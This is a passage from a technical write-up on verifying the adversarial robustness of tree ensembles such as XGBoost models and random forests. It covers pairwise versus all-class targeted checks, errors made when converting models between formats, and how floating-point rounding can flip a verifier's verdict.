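- Tree 2 returns (2, 3, 13) if height < 200. For taller people it returns (3, 17, 3) if age < 50 and (5, 0, 0) otherwise.
- Tree 3 returns (8, 1, 1) if BMI < 28. For a higher BMI it returns (1, 2, 13) if height < 200 and (1, 17, 2) otherwise.

The attacker wants class 0 and may choose any input. The table shows the summed counts for three people:

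| Age | Height | BMI | Counts | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 175 | 20 | [15, 6, 18] | 2 |
| 32 | 201 | 20 | [16, 20, 8] | 1 |
| 51 | 204 | 20 | [18, 19, 13] | 1 |

Class 0 beats class 1 by 15 to 6 for the person with a height of 175, and it beats class 2 by 16 to 8 for the person with a height of 201. Neither person gets class 0, and nobody else does either, because class 0 never beats both other classes for the same person. It beats class 1 only for people under 40 with a height below 200, and it beats class 2 only at heights of 200 or more.

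The opposite outcome is also possible. In the appendix, Devos and colleagues lower the count for class 1 by 2 in three of the leaves. The first two people still satisfy one comparison each without being assigned class 0, but the 51-year-old now has the counts [18, 17, 13] and is assigned class 0. The pairwise searches can return the same two people for both forests, although an attack exists in only one of them. The region that the appendix gives for class 0 beating class 2 also wrongly includes people aged 40 to 49 for whom the two classes tie at 16.

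Devos and colleagues add the raw leaf counts in the first forest for readability, so reproducing their result requires doing the same. Scikit-learn instead divides each leaf's counts by their total before averaging. This gives the 32-year-old with a height of 175 average probabilities of 0.455, 0.149 and 0.395, which changes the predicted class to 0. The theorem still holds because the leaves of a boosted model can hold any numbers.

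### How often the pairs leave the answer open

Devos and colleagues tested targeted attacks on XGBoost models and scikit-learn forests, using seven datasets. For each of the 500 samples in a dataset's four test sets, they targeted each incorrect class in turn, which gave 136,000 problems. They solved each problem with both the pairwise method and a new method that compares all classes at once, and kept the models small enough to avoid timeouts.

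The pairwise method correctly rules out the attack if there is another class that the target class, class 0, cannot beat anywhere in the region. If the model predicts the target class at one of the points the method finds, the attack has succeeded. The remaining problems are inconclusive because every pair has a solution, but the model doesn't predict the target class at any of the points found. The table gives their share of all problems, and the share for which the new method showed that no attack exists. Most entries come from rounded figures and may be off by a percentage point.

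| Dataset | Classes | Boosted: inconclusive | Boosted: inconclusive, no attack exists | Forest: inconclusive | Forest: inconclusive, no attack exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| img (synthetic) | 4 | 2% | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| bean | 7 | 7% | 1% | 20% | 16% |
| wine | 7 | 8% | 2% | 9% | 6% |
| mnist | 10 | 9% | 0% | 18% | 7% |
| pendigits | 10 | 12% | 4% | 17% | 11% |
| sensorless | 11 | 13% | 3% | 18% | 11% |
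| letter | 26 | 30% | 16% | 27% | 21% |

Excluding the simple synthetic dataset, the inconclusive share ranges from 7% to 30%. For boosted models, the share rises steadily with the number of classes, which makes sense because each extra class adds another condition that the target must meet at the same point.

Devos and colleagues call these 7% to 30% incorrect results in their introduction but inconclusive in their results section. The second description is more accurate. A user who assumed that an attack exists whenever every pair has a solution would be wrong only where no attack exists, which is at most 16% of problems for boosted models and 21% for forests. A user who assumed that no attack exists in the inconclusive cases would be wrong only in those where one does.

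The inconclusive share may also change with the solver, because a pair can have many solutions and another solver may return a point that happens to get the target class. Devos and colleagues note that other methods would produce exactly the same results, but that applies to whether each pair has a solution, not to which solution is returned. The share of problems in which every pair has a solution and no attack exists does not depend on the solver, so it is the better figure to reproduce.

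Their new method looks for the point where the target class's lead over its strongest rival is largest. In the three-tree forest, class 0 leads class 1 by up to 9 and class 2 by up to 8, but its best lead over both at once is −1, for the 51-year-old, so the attack is impossible. For boosted models the new method is slower than the pairwise method, because it must search the trees of every class instead of just two classes. On MNIST it took 0.84 seconds per problem on average, while the pairwise method took less than 0.01. In a forest all classes share the same trees, and on the letter dataset the new method was faster, taking 0.02 seconds while the pairwise method took 0.21.

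### Why ordinary robustness survives the reduction

The pairwise method remains valid for untargeted attacks. If one of the searches finds a point where another class scores higher than the original class, the original class doesn't have the highest score there, so the prediction has changed, even if a third class scores highest. Conversely, if the model predicts a different class at some point, that class scores higher than the original one there, so the search for that pair has a solution.

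For example, the original sample in the three-tree forest could be the 32-year-old with a height of 175, who is in class 2, with a region wide enough to include a height of 201. A search for a point where class 0 beats class 2 can return the person with the counts [16, 20, 8]. This person is in class 1, so an attack targeting class 0 has failed, but the person is still a counterexample to stability.

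In symbols, let s_o(x) be the score of the original class at the point x and s_c(x) the score of another class c. The sample is stable if the original class keeps a positive lead over its strongest rival throughout the region, and the smallest such lead is

min over x of [s_o(x) − max over c of s_c(x)] = min over c of min over x of [s_o(x) − s_c(x)].

The right-hand side is the pairwise method, which finds the smallest lead over each rival separately and then takes the smallest of the results. Both sides are equal because the order of two minimisations does not matter. A targeted attack instead requires the maximum over x of the smallest lead over any rival. Swapping a maximum and a minimum can change the value. In the three-tree forest, for example, the pairwise method gives 8, but the true value is −1.

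The argument assumes that no ties occur. In Devos and colleagues' multi-class formulation, a smallest lead of exactly 0 means that the region contains another class, but their two-class search does not count a tie as a change. To match a library that returns the first class with the highest score, a pairwise check must count a tie as a change if the other class is listed before the original one, and require a strictly higher score if it is listed after.

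The distance to the nearest untargeted counterexample is the smallest of the pairwise distances. For a targeted attack, the largest of the pairwise distances is only a lower bound on the distance to the nearest counterexample, because the nearest point where the target class outscores every other class at once may be further away or may not exist.

### Comparing all classes at once

VoTE could arguably reason about more than two classes simultaneously in 2021, although Devos and colleagues wrote in 2024 that, to their knowledge, no existing method could. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani used VoTE to check boosted models of an aircraft collision avoidance system that chooses among five advisories. One requirement was that in certain situations the system must advise either "clear of conflict" or "weak left". To violate it, another advisory must beat both permitted ones at the same point, which separate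 pairwise searches cannot establish. The requirement applied to only one model, and VoTE proved it in 634 seconds. The original system chooses the advisory with the lowest score, so Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani negated the leaf values to suit the argmax rule.

VoTE can do this because it computes every class's score for part of the region and keeps dividing that part until the answer is clear. Silva works in a similar way. According to its documentation, for L∞ regions and trees that compare one feature at a time, every class it returns occurs at some point in the region. A complete list of these classes would answer every targeted question about a sample. But the algorithm in the paper stops as soon as it finds a counterexample, so the list may be incomplete for unstable samples.

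The later work on boosted models by Calzavara and colleagues still covers only two classes, and they describe one-versus-rest as a standard way to encode more. One-versus-rest trains a separate model for each class to distinguish it from all the others, whereas one-versus-other is a verification method. Checking only the original class's model can give a false "stable" verdict. Suppose class 0 has a score of +0.4 and class 1 a score of +0.1, and a permitted change turns these into +0.2 and +0.5. If class 0's score stays positive under every permitted change, a two-class verifier run on that model alone finds no counterexample, even though the full model can now predict class 1.

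## Converting the trained model without changing what it computes

Each training library saves trees in its own format, and most verifiers read a different one. Silva accepts only its own format, according to the copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms. VoTE loads JSON files, according to Törnblom's documentation. The get_addtree function in Veritas converts XGBoost, LightGBM and scikit-learn models to Veritas's own representation. A related program, which laudv describes in *treeck*, converts XGBoost models and then translates them into formulas for the SMT solver Z3.

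If a converter changes what the model computes, two verifiers can contradict each other even though each is correct about the file it received.

### The split rule

The prediction code in scikit-learn 1.7.2 (Debian's copy of *_tree.pyx*) sends an input to the left branch if x ≤ k, where x is the feature value and k is the threshold. XGBoost (2021) sends it left only if x < k. LightGBM and CatBoost group x = k with the smaller values, as scikit-learn does, although CatBoost's code tests whether x > k.

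The rules x ≤ k and x < k differ only at x = k, but a perturbation region can end there. In the two-tree model, the sample (100, 50) is unstable in the closed region with ε = 1, because tree 1 splits at x1 ≤ 99 and the region includes x1 = 99. If a converter writes the rule as x1 < 99, an input with x1 = 99 gets +0.3 from tree 1. The smallest reachable sum is then 0.2, so a sound verifier reports the sample as stable even though the trained model puts (99, 50) in class 0.

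Reading XGBoost's x < k as x ≤ k can hide real counterexamples or produce false ones. Suppose a feature has the value 100 and the region is closed with ε = 1, so it runs from 99 to 101. If k = 101, the correct rule sends 101 to the right, but the misread rule makes the right branch unreachable and can hide a counterexample there. If k = 99, the misread rule sends 99 to the left branch, which should be unreachable, and can produce a false counterexample. Such thresholds are common in whole-number data because XGBoost's default training method usually takes thresholds from values in the data, whereas scikit-learn uses midpoints.

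A converter can preserve the rule x ≤ 99 by changing it to x < 99.0000076, where the new threshold is approximately the next 32-bit number above 99. No 32-bit input lies between the two thresholds, so both rules send every such input to the same branch. A verifier that searches the real numbers could still return a value in the gap, which is one of the rounding problems covered in the next section.

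Negating the feature avoids the gap. If y = −x, then x > 99 is equivalent to y < −99 for all real numbers. The converter negates the feature and its thresholds and swaps the two branches at each node that uses it. The region's limits must also be negated and swapped, so 99 to 101 becomes −101 to −99.

The same problem arises in programs that evaluate models. The prediction code in RAPIDS, Nvidia's collection of GPU libraries, tests numerical splits only with a strict comparison, so importing a scikit-learn model correctly requires the same kind of adjustment.

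### Leaf values and the constant

The parser in XGBoost's *Demonstration for parsing JSON/UBJSON tree model files* reads leaf values from split_conditions, which also holds the other nodes' thresholds. The JSON files have another field, base_weights, that is easy to mistake for the source of leaf values.

A forum thread, *Math behind XGBRegressor.predict*, gives the numbers for a model with a single split. The base weights of its two leaves are −0.607 and −0.347, and the leaf values are −0.182 and −0.104. Each leaf value is the base weight multiplied by 0.3, XGBoost's default learning rate. Adding the model's constant of 0.5 to the left leaf's value gives a prediction of 0.318, but a converter that used the base weight would give −0.107.

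Some models also need each tree's output multiplied by a weight. XGBoost's DART method, which randomly leaves out trees during training, stores these weights in a separate list and does not scale the leaves, according to XGBoost's *Introduction to Model IO*. A converter that ignores the list adds every tree at full weight.

XGBoost also adds a constant, base_score, to the sum of the trees' outputs. In a two-class model, base_score is normally a probability, which the library converts to log-odds before adding it. A base score of 0.4 becomes ln(0.4/0.6), or about −0.405.

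Suppose the two-tree model had this constant. In the open region with ε = 1 around (100, 50), the trees can sum to 0.5 or 0.2, so the scores are 0.095 and −0.205. The sample is in class 1 but is unstable. If a converter drops the constant, the scores become 0.5 and 0.2. If it adds 0.4 without transforming it, they become 0.9 and 0.6. Both converted models assign the sample to the correct class, but the sample is stable in both.

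Core ML Tools, Apple's model converter, had an error of this kind. It assumed a constant of 0.5 or 0.0, although newer versions of XGBoost estimate the constant from the training data. In *Update XGBoost max supported version to 3.0.2*, the contributor sid22669 (2026) tested four kinds of model and declared the converter fully compatible, but reported two days later that predictions did not match. The converter relied on XGBoost's readable dump of the trees, which describes splits and leaves but not the constant. A reviewer then pointed out that the test for the proposed fix covered only regression, although the constant has a different meaning in classifiers.

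The constant can also change between XGBoost versions. Version 3.0 introduced a new way to estimate it, so rerunning an old training script can produce a different model. Since version 3.1, models with several classes have a separate constant for each class, according to XGBoost's *3.1.0 (2025 Sep 22)* (2025).

In *Bug Report*, guillaume-vignal reports that that change broke the XGBoost loader in SHAP, a library for explaining predictions, because the loader expected a single number and received a list. A loading failure is less dangerous than a converter that silently uses the wrong constant.

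### Class order

In a boosted model with several classes, the converter must assign every tree to the correct class. LightGBM stores the trees in rotation, according to the *Development documentation* for lleaves, a program that compiles LightGBM models into faster code. With three classes and 100 rounds of training, the file contains 300 trees, and the first three belong to classes 0, 1 and 2. A converter that assigned the first 100 trees to class 0 would give that class trees from all three classes. XGBoost records each tree's class in a list called tree_info.

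Class numbers can also differ from labels. If a forest distinguishes the digits 2 and 6, scikit-learn stores them as classes 0 and 1. A script that compares the verifier's class numbers with the original labels will count every sample as misclassified.

### Missing values

The rule for missing values matters mainly for test samples that already lack a value, because perturbing a number does not normally make it missing. In scikit-learn and XGBoost, each node stores which branch missing values follow. Replacing a missing value with a number such as −999 is therefore unsafe, because −999 goes left at every ordinary threshold, while the original model may send the missing value right at some of them. If missing features stay missing throughout the perturbation region, the converter can make a separate model for each pattern of missing features by replacing every node that tests a missing feature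 with the branch the missing value would follow.

CatBoost's default for missing values is simpler to reproduce. A copy of its interface on Tessl gives the default as "Min", which treats a missing value as smaller than all others. Replacing the missing value with any number below all of the feature's thresholds has the same effect.

LightGBM's setting for missing values can be None, NaN ("not a number", the usual code for a missing value) or Zero. Under None, LightGBM replaces NaN with 0.0 and ignores the node's default branch, according to lleaves. Under Zero, the number 0 counts as missing, so a node with threshold 5 and a default branch to the right sends −1 and 1 left but 0 right. The inputs that reach a leaf then no longer form a box, and a verifier that considers only the threshold can be wrong about any region that contains 0.

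The storage format of the input can also change which branches a tree follows. Sparse matrices save space by leaving out zeros. Scikit-learn treats the omitted entries as 0, whereas XGBoost's tree models treat them as missing. If digit images are stored this way, XGBoost treats every black pixel as missing, so a verifier that receives ordinary zeros may follow different branches than XGBoost does.

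Exporters can get the missing-value rule wrong too. In February 2025 a contributor, wuciting, reported that LightGBM's C++ export skipped the threshold check for values that were present when the node used certain codes for missing values. A maintainer asked for a reproducible example or a test showing the problem.

In the scikit-learn 1.7.2 code that Debian hosts, `decision_path` can report a different path from the one used for prediction when a value is missing. Predictions use `apply`, which follows each node's branch for missing values, while `decision_path` always sends them to the right.

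### Categorical splits

A categorical split tests whether a value belongs to a set of categories. LightGBM stores the set as a number whose binary digits mark the set's members. In the example from lleaves, the root node has the number 576, which is 2^6 + 2^9, so categories 6 and 9 go left and all others go right. The same node has a "threshold" of 0, which is only an index used to find that number. A converter that treated this 0 as an ordinary threshold would produce the rule x ≤ 0.

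XGBoost uses the opposite direction from LightGBM. In an older copy of its *categorical.h*, the stored categories go right and all others go left. A converter that used LightGBM's direction for XGBoost models would swap the branches at every categorical node.

A verifier that accepts only thresholds can represent the split on categories 6 and 9, even though they do not form an interval. Thresholds at 5.5, 6.5, 8.5 and 9.5 separate the two categories from the rest. The numbers are still arbitrary labels, so category 7 should not count as a small change from category 6 in the perturbation region.

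The data must also use the same number for each category as the model does. Since version 3.1, XGBoost has saved the categories in the model and recoded new data to match. Data coded separately for a verifier must use the same numbers.

Forests in scikit-learn long had no categorical splits, and scikit-learn's *Decision Trees* lists them as unsupported. The developers added them to the development code on 10 July 2026. The new code in scikit-learn's *_utils.pxd* sends a sample left if its category is among those stored for the split, as LightGBM does. Converters that assume every scikit-learn split has a numerical threshold will need an update.

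| | scikit-learn forests | XGBoost | LightGBM | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes left if | x ≤ k | x < k | x ≤ k | x ≤ k |
| Missing value | branch stored in each node | branch stored in each node | depends on the setting and the node | below all other values by default |
| Stored categories | go left (development code) | go right | go left | hashed or turned into numbers |
| Constant | none | base_score | included in the first trees | separate bias |
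| Classes | all in each leaf | one tree per class by default | one tree per class, in rotation | all in each leaf |

### Digits in a text export

Converting a floating-point number to text and back can change its value. A 32-bit number may need 9 significant digits to be recovered exactly, and a 64-bit number may need 17. If an export prints only 6, the adjusted threshold of 99.0000076 becomes 99 again, and the verdict for the sample (100, 50) changes.

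The sample LightGBM file in the lleaves documentation lists a leaf value to all 17 digits, as 12.616231057968633. It lists the average value at an internal node as 10.182, but predictions do not use that number.

XGBoost has separate functions for saving a model and for dumping it in readable form. The dump is meant for interpretation and visualisation, and XGBoost does not support loading it back. Converters should start from the saved model, whose JSON format has a documented structure. Programs that write JSON should ignore the computer's regional settings, which in some countries can cause 0.5 to be written as 0,5.

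### Converting the model there and back

Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani checked their conversion with a method called translation validation. It tests the result of each conversion and does not require a proof that the converter is correct for every possible model. If F is the original set of trees, conv is the converter and conv⁻¹ is a program that reverses it, the check requires F = conv⁻¹(conv(F)). In their experiment, this involved four steps:

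1. Take a random forest or boosted model in Silva's format.
2. Convert it to VoTE's format with a program called Silva2VoTE.
3. Convert the result back to Silva's format.
4. Accept the conversion only if the recovered model equals the original.

Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani used models that Ranzato and Zanella had trained with scikit-learn and CatBoost. They noticed that Silva's files store leaf values as 32-bit integers, whereas VoTE's use 64-bit floating-point numbers. Silva normalises the integers during its analysis, so they added the same normalisation to VoTE's input chain. After that, they found no discrepancies in any of the models.

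Normalisation can change the predicted class, as it did for the 32-year-old in the three-tree forest. Without normalisation, leaves with many training samples outweigh the others.

This explanation fits random forests, whose leaves store counts of training samples. CatBoost leaf values are fractions, and Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani do not explain how Silva represents them as integers.

A round trip detects lost information well. If a model has a constant of 0.4 and the converter drops it, the reverse program cannot recover it, and the comparison fails. But the method misses an error that both directions share. Suppose one format splits on x ≤ k and the other on x < k, and both store only the feature and k. The converter copies the threshold 99, the reverse program copies it back, and the recovered file is identical to the original, but the two models still give different outputs at x1 = 99.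 This is a concern for Silva because its paper and its documentation give different split rules.

The check also started from Silva's files, so it did not cover the earlier conversion from scikit-learn or CatBoost to Silva's format. An error in that conversion would give Silva and VoTE the same wrong model, and their verdicts would still agree.

Some formats do not allow a round trip. CatBoost can export models with numerical features to ONNX, a common exchange format, but cannot load them back. Treelite, a library for exchanging tree models, can import a model from JSON, but the JSON it exports differs from the JSON it imported, according to *Specifying models using JSON string* in its documentation.

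A check that requires identical files can also reject a correct conversion. ONNX represents LightGBM's test for categories 6 and 9 as two nodes, one for each category, which changes the tree but not its predictions. Reordering the trees also leaves the predictions unchanged in exact arithmetic, but it can affect the verification results. VoTE processes trees in file order, so a different order can change the running time and therefore which samples time out.

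### Comparing scores

The missing check compares the training library's output directly with the verifier's own evaluation of the converted model. It should use raw scores, because many errors change the score without changing the predicted class. In the example with a constant of 0.4, dropping the constant changes the score of (100, 50) from 0.095 to 0.5 but leaves it in class 1.

XGBoost returns raw scores with the option output_margin, LightGBM with raw_score, and CatBoost with the prediction type RawFormulaVal. For a scikit-learn forest, the average class probabilities serve the same purpose.

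Test samples alone are not enough to check the conversion, since few of them lie exactly on a threshold. For example, the sample (100, 50) has a score of 0.5 whether tree 1 uses x1 ≤ 99 or x1 < 99. At (99, 50), the correct score is −0.4, but x1 < 99 gives 0.5.

For every comparison in the model, the investigator should construct three inputs that reach the node, with the feature set to k, the next number below it and the next number above it. Kumar's model has 2,280 comparisons, so this would take 6,840 inputs, which a computer can evaluate almost instantly. The steps must be large enough that the library doesn't round them away. For example, scikit-learn rounds 64-bit inputs to 32 bits, so a number only slightly above 99 may become 99.

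The inputs should also reach every leaf, because a perturbation region can include leaves that no test sample reaches. Comparing one tree at a time makes an error easier to locate and prevents errors in different trees from cancelling out. For models with missing values or categorical features, lleaves is a good example to follow. Its developers test every combination of split type, default branch and missing-value setting against LightGBM itself, because LightGBM's file format is undocumented.

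The pattern of differences often reveals the cause:

| Difference between the scores | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| the same amount for every input | wrong or missing constant |
| the same factor for every input | learning rate, or a sum instead of an average |
| only where a feature equals a threshold | split rule |
| only for samples with missing values | wrong branch for missing values |
| correct scores under the wrong classes | class order |
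| tiny and irregular | rounding |

Running the verifier's counterexamples through the original model also helps, but it detects only conversion errors that create false counterexamples. If an error hides a real counterexample, the verifier reports the sample as stable and returns no input to test. The score comparison can detect both kinds of error, so it should come before any verification run.

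## Rounding errors in the model and in the verifier

Computers usually store fractions in floating-point format, which works like scientific notation with a fixed number of binary digits. A 32-bit number has 24 binary digits, or about 7 decimal digits, and a 64-bit number has 53, or about 16 decimal digits. The computer rounds the result of each operation to the nearest number it can store. The relative error of one rounding is at most u, which is 2⁻²⁴ (about 6.0 × 10⁻⁸) in 32 bits and 2⁻⁵³ (about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶) in 64 bits.

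Binary floating point can store numbers such as 99 and 100.5 exactly, but it has to round 0.1. The binary digits of 0.1 never end, just as the decimal digits of 1/3 never end.

A tree ensemble does little arithmetic. It compares features with thresholds and adds up leaf values, and rounding in either operation can change the verification result.

### Comparing a feature with a threshold

The number stored for 0.1 is about 0.1000000015 in 32 bits and about 0.100000000000000006 in 64 bits. If a node tests x ≤ 0.1 with a 64-bit threshold, an input of 0.1 stored in 64 bits equals the threshold and goes left, but the same input stored in 32 bits is slightly larger and goes right.

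Scikit-learn rounds inputs to 32 bits but keeps thresholds in 64 bits, so a verifier that leaves inputs in 64 bits can place a sample in a different leaf than the library does. XGBoost stores both numbers in 32 bits and sends an input x left if x < k, where k is the threshold. An input of 0.1 therefore equals a threshold of 0.1 and goes right. If a verifier leaves the input in 64 bits, the input is slightly smaller than the 32-bit threshold and goes left.

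The tiny error in the input can change the score substantially. In the two-tree model, taking the wrong branch in tree 1 changes the score by 0.9.

A verifier also rounds when it computes the ends of the perturbation region, x − ε and x + ε. For example, suppose a sample has the value 0.1, the region is closed with ε = 0.2, and a node tests x ≤ 0.3. In exact arithmetic, the region ends at 0.3, so no input goes right. In 64-bit arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 is 0.30000000000000004, which makes the right branch reachable and can produce a false counterexample.

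Rounding can also make a verifier miss a real counterexample. Suppose the sample is 0.7, ε is 0.1, and the node tests x < 0.8. In exact arithmetic, the region includes 0.8, which goes right. In 64-bit arithmetic, 0.7 + 0.1 gives 0.7999999999999999, so the verifier checks only the left branch. In 32-bit arithmetic, the sum is exactly the number stored for 0.8, so the verifier checks both branches. Two verifiers that differ only in precision can therefore give contradictory results for this sample.

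Such cases require a threshold almost exactly at the end of a region. They should be rare for measurements with many digits but are more likely for data recorded to one or two decimals, especially in XGBoost models whose thresholds are values from the data.

### Adding up the leaf values

If three trees return 0.1, 0.2 and −0.3, their outputs sum to zero in decimal arithmetic, which is a tie. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, the sum is about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷, so a model that predicts class 1 for positive scores predicts class 1.

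The order of addition can change the class as well. If four trees return 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and −0.6, adding them in that order gives about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ and class 1. Adding 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.6 gives exactly 0 and class 0. The order can vary between runs even within a single library. When scikit-learn evaluates a forest on several threads, each thread adds its tree's probabilities to the total when it finishes.

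The formula for averaging the trees' outputs in a random forest also affects rounding. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani point out that some libraries may divide each tree's output by the number of trees before adding, while VoTE adds first and divides once. Suppose 3 out of 10 trees return a fraud probability of 1, the others return 0, and the application raises an alarm above 0.3. Adding first gives 3/10, which the computer stores as the same number as 0.3, so there is no alarm. Dividing first gives 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.30000000000000004, which raises the alarm.

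There is a simple limit on the error. Each addition changes the running total by a relative error of at most u, and each leaf value passes through at most B − 1 additions, where B is the number of trees. If S is the sum of the leaf values' sizes, ignoring their signs, then

|computed sum − exact sum| ≤ B · u · S.

The standard factor for bounding the rounding error of k additions is γ_k = ku/(1 − ku), which *TAO* (2025) also uses for neural networks. Summing B trees takes k = B − 1 additions, and γ_k is then smaller than B · u for up to 4,096 trees in 32-bit arithmetic and for far more in 64-bit. If the model has a constant, it counts as one more tree.

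For a whole perturbation region, S should be the sum of the largest absolute leaf value in each tree. With 100 trees and leaf values between −0.1 and 0.1, S is at most 10. The error is then at most 6.0 × 10⁻⁵ in 32-bit arithmetic and 1.1 × 10⁻¹³ in 64-bit arithmetic.

The investigator should flag a sample if the smallest lead that the verifier computes for the original class in the region lies between −(E₁ + E₂) and E₁ + E₂, where E₁ is the verifier's error limit and E₂ is the library's. With two classes and a single score, the lead is the score's distance from the decision threshold. When the model compares separate class scores, each limit must cover the errors in both scores.

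If a tool returns only a verdict, the investigator can run it again with the model's constant raised by E₁ + E₂, and once more with the constant lowered by the same amount from its original value. Samples whose verdict changes need a closer look.

The limit assumes the worst case, and actual errors are usually much smaller because some cancel out. *TAO* therefore also measures errors on representative inputs and derives thresholds from their percentiles. An investigator could do the same by comparing 32-bit scores with more precise ones. Such a threshold helps sort disagreements by likely cause, but it cannot prove that rounding was harmless on another input.

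The rule also covers only errors in the addition. If an input takes the wrong branch in a tree, the score can change by far more than E₁ + E₂.

### What verifiers compute with

SMT solvers, which Einziger and colleagues use in VeriGB, can avoid rounding. Z3, for example, can decide formulas about real numbers using exact fractions. But Jia and Rinard (2020) note in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that the SMT-based verifiers for neural networks use inexact arithmetic for speed.

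Even when a solver uses exact arithmetic, its result depends on how the converter writes the leaf values in the formula, because different values define different models. If the converter writes three leaf values as 1/10, 2/10 and −3/10, they sum to zero and the solver finds a tie. If it writes the exact values of the stored 64-bit numbers, the solver finds a sum of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁷.

VoTE and Silva use abstract interpretation, which computes with ranges instead of single values. VoTE adds up each tree's smallest leaf value to get a lower limit on the score, and each tree's largest leaf value to get an upper limit. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani prove that the score lies between these limits, but the proof assumes exact arithmetic.

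With ordinary rounding, the computed lower limit can be slightly higher than the exact score. But it cannot be higher than the score the library computes, provided that VoTE and the library add the same leaf values in the same order and precision. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so replacing a leaf value with a smaller one can never increase the computed sum. This is a good reason to copy the library's arithmetic.

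The method of Kantchelian and colleagues uses mixed-integer solvers, which work with floating-point numbers and accept small violations of the constraints. By default, Gurobi allows a constraint to be off by up to 10⁻⁶ and an integer variable by up to 10⁻⁵. It also stops when the best solution is within 0.01% of the proven bound. The CPLEX solver has the same three defaults.

These tolerances can change the score more than rounding in the sum does. If each of 100 trees shifts a weight of 10⁻⁵ to a leaf whose value differs by 0.2, the score changes by 2 × 10⁻⁴, more than three times the 32-bit limit calculated above. The solver can then report a counterexample that does not hold for the model.

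The solver's stopping rule affects the distance. If the solver stops with a counterexample at 1.00005 and a proven lower limit of 0.99996, the user cannot conclude that the sample is stable at ε = 1, because another counterexample may exist at 0.99998. A "stable" verdict should rely on the proven limit, not on the best counterexample found.

### How a public implementation handles thresholds

Chen, Zhang and colleagues published a Gurobi-based implementation of the Kantchelian method for XGBoost models. Its guard value sets a small distance between counterexamples and the thresholds they cross. Users can also round the thresholds to a chosen number of digits.

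The rounding precision and the guard value depend on each other. According to the documentation, if thresholds are rounded to the nearest 10⁻⁶, the guard value should be below 5 × 10⁻⁷. This limit is half the smallest possible gap between two different rounded thresholds, so a larger guard could push a counterexample out of its intended interval.

The guard value can also change a verdict. For the sample (100, 50) in the two-tree model, the nearest counterexample is (99, 50), at a distance of exactly 1. With a guard of 4 × 10⁻⁷ below the threshold, the program would find a point at a distance of 1.0000004 and treat the sample as stable at ε = 1.

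The guard must also suit the scale of the data. Near 99, neighbouring 32-bit floats are about 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ apart, so XGBoost rounds 98.9999996 back to 99. If the node tests x < 99, the counterexample no longer crosses the threshold. For data scaled to [0, 1], which Chen and colleagues use, the spacing is at most 6.0 × 10⁻⁸, so rounding does not remove the same guard.

Chen and colleagues warn that if thresholds are not rounded, XGBoost's own prediction function may not confirm some counterexamples, because the change to the input is too small. Their implementation reads a text dump with at most 8 digits, and some thresholds in it differ by less than 10⁻⁸. They therefore wrote a separate prediction function that evaluates the dumped trees, and state that it should always confirm the counterexamples. Such a confirmation shows only that a counterexample is valid for the dumped trees, while a user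 of XGBoost needs to know whether it also works in XGBoost.

### The ideal model and the deployed program

The ideal model is the mathematical function, with real-valued inputs and exact sums. The deployed program is the software that computes the predictions, including its rounding. A verifier's result can be correct for one and wrong for the other.

Suppose a forest has a single tree that tests x ≤ 0.1, and the sample is 0.05 with a closed region of radius ε = 0.05. In the ideal model, every input from 0 to 0.1 goes left, so the sample is stable. Scikit-learn rounds an input of 0.1 to about 0.1000000015 and sends it right. If the right leaf has a different class, the deployed program has a counterexample that the ideal model lacks.

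*Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) argues that verification should target the network as it runs in practice, with floating-point numbers and any possible order of addition. Jia and Rinard suggest reporting which prediction programs a verifier's results apply to. The guarantees in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) are instead for exact real arithmetic, so they do not cover any particular program's rounding.

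Zombori and colleagues have the better argument for someone who must defend a deployed system. The ideal model is still useful for comparing tools because it gives them a common function that does not depend on the processor or library version.

The main tree verifiers make different claims:

| Tool | Arithmetic | What a verdict describes |
|---|---|---|
| VoTE, 2019 paper | 32-bit floating point, adding before dividing | a program with the same precision and formula |
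| VoTE, 2021 paper | proofs with fractions, leaf values in 64-bit floating point | the ideal model in the proofs |
| Silva | proofs with real numbers, leaf values normalised to 64-bit floating point | the ideal model in the proofs |
| VeriGB | a formula for an SMT solver | the model written in the formula |
| Gurobi implementation by Chen and colleagues | floating point with tolerances and a guard value | the trees in the text dump, within those tolerances |

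Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani chose 32-bit precision in 2019 to reproduce the calculation errors of scikit-learn and CatBoost. However, scikit-learn's forests store and add leaf probabilities in 64 bits, so 32-bit leaf values would not reproduce their errors exactly. The 64-bit leaf values in the later version match these forests more closely.

### Evidence from tree ensembles

No study appears to have measured how often rounding changes a robustness verdict for tree ensembles. Chen and colleagues warn that it can happen but give no counts.

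Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani found equal counts for Silva and VoTE, but this is only weak evidence about rounding errors. Whole-number pixels, a radius of 1 and thresholds halfway between whole numbers all fit exactly in 32 bits. Both tools also used 64-bit leaf values, so they may have made the same errors.

Comparing an exact solver, such as Z3, with one that has tolerances, such as Gurobi, is more informative. *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (Chandra, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) used both to run the same searches of boosted models for "glitches", places where a small increase in one feature changes the output abruptly and a further increase reverses the change.

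Z3 finished every search on four of the 15 models. On those four, each solver found glitches in 18 searches and none in the other 14. The totals also match for each model, but the solvers could still have given opposite answers for individual features. Even if all 32 answers agreed, the true disagreement rate could be as high as about 9%.

Exact answers also took much longer to compute. On one of the four models, Z3 averaged 1,149 seconds per search, while Gurobi averaged 0.78 seconds. On ten of the other models, Z3 did not finish any search within the 5,000-second limit.

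An investigator can estimate the risk for a particular model without an exact solver by counting the samples that the summation rule flags and, separately, the samples with a threshold within a few roundings of either end of their region. If both counts are zero, rounding in the model's sums and comparisons cannot explain a contradiction, although solver tolerances still might.

### Evidence from neural networks

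Researchers have studied the problem more thoroughly in neural networks, which pass an input through several layers of multiplications and additions. Jia and Rinard tested MIPVerify, a complete verifier that uses Gurobi, on networks trained to recognise MNIST digits and small colour photographs from the CIFAR10 dataset. They looked for images that MIPVerify wrongly reported as stable, in three steps:

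1. Take an image that MIPVerify reports as stable and darken it until the verdict is about to change.
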